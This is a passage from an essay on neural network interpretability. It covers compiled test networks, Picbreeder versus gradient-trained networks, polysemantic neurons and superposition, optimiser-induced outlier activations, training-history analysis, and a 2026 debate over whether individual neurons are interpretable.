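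Researchers can also test the methods on networks whose workings they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into the weights of a transformer. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used two such networks to check a program that finds circuits automatically, and it recovered the right connections. Compiled networks are unusually tidy, though, since each variable normally has its own place. Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to carry out chosen algorithms in chosen parts, with weights that looked more like those of ordinary networks.

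In all these test networks, unlike in ordinary ones, a person decided what each part should do, so the assumption that the parts have purposes is true from the start. A method's success on them is useful evidence that it can find a design when there is one, but the method may also appear to find one in a network that has none.

### The same picture from two kinds of search

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture but were found by different kinds of search. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked from a set and got slightly altered versions. Visitors often continued from where others had stopped. After many such choices, one line of images led to a skull, which nobody had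 set out to draw.

The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced almost identical images but differed internally. In the Picbreeder network, many neurons showed patterns clearly related to the face, including its left-right symmetry. Changing one weight could open the mouth, and changing another could close an eye. In the trained network, the neurons' patterns were jumbled, and changing a weight usually just distorted the picture.

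An engineer who knew only the task would have had no reason to expect this. Both networks drew the skull well, but only the Picbreeder network had separate parts for the mouth and the eyes, so drawing the skull well is not enough to produce them. The Picbreeder result fits better with the experiments on changing goals, in which artificial evolution produced modules when successive tasks shared subproblems. Picbreeder's visitors kept changing what they wanted, and a network in which each weight changed one sensible feature of the image would have given them more attractive variants to choose from.

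The comparison covers only a few pictures, and the trained network was trained on just one target. A language model trains on an enormous range of text, which may have some of the same effect as the visitors' choices. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same jumbled internal structure, but their evidence for this is much weaker than for the skull. The researchers made the comparison by intervening on the networks, changing weights and looking at the resulting pictures. Only the explanation of the difference depends on claims about how each search chose among designs.

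### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A well-known neuron in an image network responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to describe a network one neuron at a time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define polysemanticity as a neuron encoding several features to cope with the limited number of neurons. Their definition therefore includes a claim about why neurons encode several features and what purpose this serves.

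Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made this claim in *Zoom In* (2020), where they called the sharing superposition. Suppose part of a network has to report both cats and cars but can pass on only one number. It can send 1 for a cat, −1 for a car and 0 for neither. One later neuron can then detect cats by responding to positive numbers, and another can detect cars by responding to negative ones. The scheme fails only when a picture contains both a cat and a car, because 1 and −1 add up to 0. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, that happens in one picture in 10,000. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks packed features together when the features were rare, but mostly did not when the features were common.

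Victor Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2023 that sharing can also be an accident. The weights start out random, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to some neuron than to the rest, and training may strengthen whichever connection is ahead. Two features will sometimes start ahead on the same neuron. With *n* features and *m* neurons, the expected number of pairs that do is

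*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*m*

Even with 1,000 neurons for only 100 features, about five pairs of features share a neuron. On this account the sharing is a by-product, like the spandrels of St Mark's, and does nothing for the network.

Removing the neuron from the trained network can't show which account is right, because if the neuron carries both signals, the network gets worse at cats and at cars under either account. But the two accounts imply different results for other training runs. If features share neurons because space is limited, the sharing should stop when the network has more space than it needs. If the sharing was an accident, some will remain, and different random starting weights should pair different features.

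Because many researchers accepted superposition, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easy to name, but sparse autoencoders can also extract such features from transformers whose weights are still random. Being easy to name is therefore weak evidence that training put a feature there for a reason.

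### Leftovers and the history of training

The best example of a by-product of training may be some numbers inside language models that are far larger than those around them. They appear in a few coordinates of the channel that carries information from layer to layer. This is odd because nothing in a transformer's basic design makes any coordinate special. One could rotate the whole channel, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. In 2023 Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Olah ruled out several explanations and suspected that the cause was Adam, the most popular variant of gradient descent.

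Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. Rotating the coordinates would not change the path of plain gradient descent, but it would change Adam's, because Adam treats each coordinate separately. In 2024 Prannay Kaul and colleagues tested this by making Adam work in rotated coordinates. They also changed a step in the attention mechanism. Kurtosis, a standard measure of extreme values that equals 3 for a bell curve, fell from 1,657 to 3.1. An analyst who had tried to explain why the extremes were in those coordinates by how this helped the task would have been mistaken.

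Yet an ordinary model may come to depend on its outsized numbers. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that setting a handful of the largest to zero ruined several language models, while setting them to their average values did almost no harm. These numbers apparently served as constants. So a part can be essential even if the optimiser caused its odd form. The removal test shows that the model depends on the part, but not how the part arose.

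Naomi Saphra argued in a 2023 essay, "Interpretability Creationism", that researchers should use the history of training to settle such questions. The essay opens with an old European belief that a small bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. People could go on believing this as long as they didn't ask how the behaviour had evolved. Saphra thinks researchers who study only a finished network are liable to make up similar stories about its parts.

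This advice is easier to follow for networks than for animals. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that researchers can record every weight, slope and error during training. They can also rerun the training with something changed. Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues did this in 2023 with a language model in which parts of the attention mechanism came to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The links appeared suddenly, and the model's scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. Suppressing the links throughout training made the model worse at grammar, but suppressing them only briefly at the beginning produced a slightly better final model. Tests on the finished model could not have revealed that the links had been hindering something else during training.

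The networks that add in the Pizza way may contain another kind of leftover. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle had a companion that worked best on exactly the opposite pairs where the main circle failed. The companions added little to accuracy, although this match looks like clever design. The three main circles alone got 99.7 per cent of answers right, and the three companions alone got 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues guess that the companions formed early, when they made up for the main circles' weaknesses, and that the penalty on large weights later made them almost irrelevant. They did not test this by following the circles through training, though the records would make this fairly easy.

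History helps only if researchers know which part to follow. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that gradient descent selects among circuits much as nature selects among organisms. The essay ends up treating this idea as the easier half of the problem, because its predictions differ considerably depending on what counts as one circuit. Biologists can usually tell where one organism ends and another begins, but it's not obvious that this question has an answer for two circuits that share half their neurons.

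### Whether neurons were clean all along

In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on single neurons too soon. The boldest claim came from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Goodfire's Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures treat a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

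Cammarata was one of the researchers who first reported polysemantic neurons, and now thinks they misread their main examples. The essay argues that these neurons grew from detecting one thing to detecting other, related things, rather than having unrelated features packed into them or combined by accident. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the things it detected were unrelated.

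Two of Cammarata's experiments bear on the idea that networks pack features together to save space. The first varied the size of an image network over a 300-fold range. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car, rather than the many mixtures of unrelated features that the idea predicts. The second experiment kept the size and training data the same but used a more modern layout. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense in the old layout, while 99 to 100 per cent did in the new one. The new layout added no neurons, so a shortage of them can't explain why so few made sense in the old one.

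These are good tests because the rival explanations predict different results when the conditions of training change. The 90 per cent figure is less certain. Cammarata says it depends on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak responses, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. Explaining neurons by growth is also risky, because one can imagine a chain of associations between almost any two topics. Such an explanation is convincing only where somebody has watched the neuron pass through the steps.

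In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how neurons affect a model's output rather than what activates them. One neuron responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospels, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

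The example resembles the old puzzle about what the frog's eye is for. The neuron seems to have two jobs if we go by everything that triggers it, but only one if we go by its effects. However, the model usually got a fact wrong only when the researchers changed many neurons, so even a neuron with a clear job may not explain an answer on its own.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a language model at each step, and its error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another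 model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random one 95 per cent of the time. They accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

The 2.9 per cent came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many at each step. Whether this counts against Cammarata depends on what "clean" means, because each part may be easy to understand even if the whole model has far too many parts for anyone to follow.

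Almost all of these results come from interventions. Switching off a neuron has the same effect whether gradient descent, a programmer or luck produced it, so the results about sparseness and about the word "John" would hold even if training optimised nothing. The claim that neurons grow into neighbouring territory, however, requires a record of what happened during training, but it doesn't depend on the result being good.

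Averages may also hide the cases that people most want to find. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Suppose someone looked at ordinary photographs and described the wicker unit in the mushroom app as "responds to baskets and raises the score for edible". The description would be accurate and would predict the unit's activity very well. But if only one photograph in 10,000 showed death caps in a basket, switching the unit off would hardly change the average error across all the photographs, and the description would not alarm anyone who hadn't considered that people might put poisonous mushrooms in baskets.
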